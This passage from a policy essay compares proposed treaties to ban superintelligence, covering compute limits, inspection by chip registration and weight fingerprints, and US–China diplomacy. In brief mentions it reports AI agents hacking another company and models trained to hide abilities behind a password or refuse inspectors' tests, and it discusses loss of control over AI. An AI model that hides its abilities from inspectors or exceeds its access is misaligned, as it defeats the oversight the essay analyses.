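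The comparison does not address any specific evidence. A UN science report on the Hugging Face hack, released that week, had just warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, two of the people Trump was relying on to win the race, also disagreed with him and went to the UN that week to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

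Aguirre thinks the race is bad for national security. In the chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human, he calls it "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first", because a system that nobody controls would take power from the country that built it. He would replace the "Manhattan project" for AGI that some Americans want with an "Apollo project" for AI that people can trust. The government would pay for security features in chips, mathematical proofs that an off-switch works, and scientific research using AI. Most of this would be worth doing whatever China did.

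His argument against racing is only as strong as the case that people would lose control of AGI. If a general believed that engineers could keep AGI obedient, the first table would apply, and the general would be right to fear a rival who had it. The argument also gives countries no reason to hold back on obedient systems that run factories or call centres.

### What the draft treaties would do

Campaigners have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed design is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a broader plan in three phases. The American and British bills contain no treaty text but would require their governments to seek a treaty.

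| Proposal | Banned | Still allowed | Who inspects | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Existing models; narrow uses | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that is superhuman at general tasks, improves other AI, can break out, or has no provable bounds | AI that stays within known bounds | An international commission | An international tribunal rules on disputes |
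| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence; limits on precursors | Left to negotiators | "Adequate" inspectors | Left to negotiators |

MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training with that much compute costs about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier. Developers could not avoid the limit by improving an existing model, because further training above 10²³ FLOP would also be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

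The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training over many sites. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and the network design behind today's language models alone cut it about sevenfold. If research continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring, which no decent government would want to do. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, bars countries from seeking superintelligence "by any means", which would cover a method that needed hardly any compute.

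The strictest proposed treaty would exempt narrow AI, including machines that replace factory workers and drivers. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the research rules expressly permit medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and Scher and colleagues add self-driving cars. AlphaFold would need no approval. Evo 2, a DNA model, would exceed the training limit, so a similar model would need the technical body to authorise it as specialised training.

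The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could join later. A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the breach, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also impose visa bans and freeze assets. In an emergency, or when all else had failed, they could attack the facility involved by cyber or military means. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

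These rules would work much better against a small country than against the two founders, the United States and China. The council approves short-notice inspections and decides unanimously, so either founder could apparently block an inspection of itself. Neither could bomb a data centre in the other's territory without risking nuclear war. MIRI replies that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that a treaty gives them something else to try first. That is reasonable, but if either founder cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again.

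Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end America's lead, cost investors money and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. In November 2025 they also warned that it would need much more intrusive rules if somebody trained a model that could do great harm, or automate much of AI research, before the treaty began. A limit on training does nothing about a model that already exists. Companies now use AI to build their next models, and OpenAI's agents have hacked another company, so the draft's rules may already be too weak by its own standard.

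*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions that could last longer. An international laboratory would do the research that the treaty banned for everyone else. In the final phase, scientists would work towards "transformative AI under human control". Such a system could do most people's jobs. ControlAI objects to losing control of one, and the plan would not stop the system from replacing workers once it was safe.

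*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a less restrictive agreement. It would leave narrow AI alone and let developers train general models if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), a standard taken from nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate such a figure for a reactor because they know how its parts fail and have decades of records. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so at present the regulator would have to either block all new general models or accept made-up numbers.

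The duties in the two bills are looser. The Sanders–Casar bill would have its new department work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants a deal with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". In Britain, the draft from ControlAI would require the Home Secretary to hold a ministerial meeting on superintelligence every six months and report to Parliament each year on the negotiations. Ministers would be legally obliged to seek a treaty, but would not break the law if they failed to secure one. The treaty would need measures to induce other countries to join. The Home Secretary would have to talk to the Five Eyes governments, Britain's intelligence partners, but the draft does not name China. Ministers would also have to plan for superintelligence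 built abroad and rehearse the plan every six months.

### How inspectors would check

Rival countries have reason to insist on inspections. The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for any, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

The first step is to register the chips. The few factories that make them would report each new one, and the technical body would have to approve its sale. To find the chips already in use, governments would combine sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Some experts would skip the search for existing chips, since new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues disagree, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

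The draft would next require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take 18 days to do 10²² operations and five years to do 10²⁴, so a cluster that small is fairly harmless by itself. But a hundred such clusters, with about $50 million of chips in total, could in principle reach 10²⁴ in 18 days by working together over the internet. The draft therefore restricts research into training across many sites.

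Inside the building, inspectors would have to work out whether the chips were training a model or only running one. Inspectors could also hamper training by restricting the connections between chips, as Aguirre proposes. Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable, because the model spends most of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers, and updates its weights only occasionally.

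For a permitted training run, the developer would hand over its code and an estimate of the compute, and let inspectors read the data on site to protect its secrets. The inspectors could test the model at intervals and pause the run. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, to stop a developer from showing inspectors false records. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the fingerprints matched.

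They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country used 1% of its registered chips for a secret run, and the record of each chip used revealed the run, a random check of 300 chips would catch it with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Checking just 69 chips would give a slightly better than 50% chance of catching it, which was enough to deter cheating in the game above.

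Sampling cannot find unregistered chips. Smugglers seem to have moved $3 billion of chips to China. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ operations in a month. They would also draw around 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide if they are all in one place. A government could also expel the inspectors and use its registered chips. Scher and colleagues considered having countries decommission their chips, after which rebuilding might take a decade, but chose to let people keep using the AI they have.

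Secret research would be the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues think the problem is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them. But as AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Telling a specialised model from a general one

An inspector could often tell from the training data whether a large model was meant for medicine or for general use, which a count of the operations used in training would not show. A model trained only on DNA cannot draft a contract, and an inspector could confirm this in an afternoon. A driving model trained on road video would be almost as easy to check, unless its developer had started from a general model.

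A medical model trained on journals, textbooks and doctors' notes is much harder to check, because it is a language model and picks up general abilities along with the medicine. An inspector could ask it to plan a marketing campaign, but the developer might have trained it to refuse. Further training might bring the ability back, as it did with the models that hid a skill behind a password. Michaud and colleagues' experiment with Python suggests that language models do not keep each subject in a separate part, in which case it may not be possible to remove the ability permanently.

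Inspectors could clear most large scientific models but would have to treat large models built from text as general, whatever the developer called them. This would block some useful medical AI. Since both American and Chinese inspectors must approve a training run, each country could also delay the other's products and cite caution as the reason.

### Where diplomacy stands

The House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). The Conservative peer Pauline Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but expected the United States to obstruct it while Trump was president. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it would be unenforceable. Philip Hunt, who had called the debate, answered that countries had agreed on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally bad times. But armies could give up nerve gas without much loss, and no economy depended on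 it.

Trump made one concession days after his UN speech. At the end of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. ABC News reported the agreement in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) but saw no major breakthrough. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is less significant than it looks, because Trump had said that week that he would call all AI "superintelligence", as he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

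Before Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the United States and China would set up a way to notify each other of risks and exchange methods for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

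Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A channel for incidents and an exchange of testing methods resemble the first steps in MIRI's plan, which begins with promises and shared information and adds binding limits later. Without those limits, though, the two measures supply the kind of information that made the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model.

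The wider initiatives are mostly voluntary. On 1–2 September all G20 members endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which advise governments to rely on existing regulators rather than create new ones for AI (Nair, *US AI Policy Whiplash*, 2026). The Department of AI that Sanders and Casar announced the next day takes nearly the opposite approach. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

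António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham would need the consent of governments that had just endorsed principles against new regulators.

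All of these initiatives are about safety, security or control. None of them limits the replacement of workers, and none would ban any type of AI system.

### Why a treaty about jobs would be harder

If a company in Nevada lost control of a superintelligence, people in Shanghai could die, so China has a reason to want American restraint and to offer its own in return. But when an American insurer replaces its clerks, the savings and the job losses both fall mostly within the United States. Congress can tax the savings and compensate the clerks without other countries' agreement. If it forbids the replacement, American insurance costs more and foreign competitors gain. Each country therefore has a reason to automate even if it is certain that every other country has stopped. This is the situation in the first table, without a danger of extinction to give countries a reason for restraint.

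Countries would also want different things. China's working-age population is shrinking, so it has good reason to welcome machines that do people's work. The Philippines has a large outsourcing industry that American software could badly hurt, but it has little to offer the United States in exchange for not selling that software.

Governments have tried to regulate work by treaty before. The International Labour Organization began in 1919 partly because countries feared they could not improve working conditions if their competitors did not. Britain and the United States never ratified its first convention, which limited industrial workers to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Compliance with that limit could at least be checked by counting hours. An inspector enforcing a treaty on labour-replacing AI would have to visit offices rather than data centres and decide, for each employer, whether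 the software had replaced a worker or helped one.

A treaty to share the money might be easier. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax on large companies' profits, although the United States has since secured an exemption from much of it for its own companies. A safety treaty could also give jobs some protection. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might refuse to lift the ban on superintelligence until they had dealt with unemployment as well as the risk of losing control. That condition would be optional, and employers could meanwhile keep replacing people with the models they already had.
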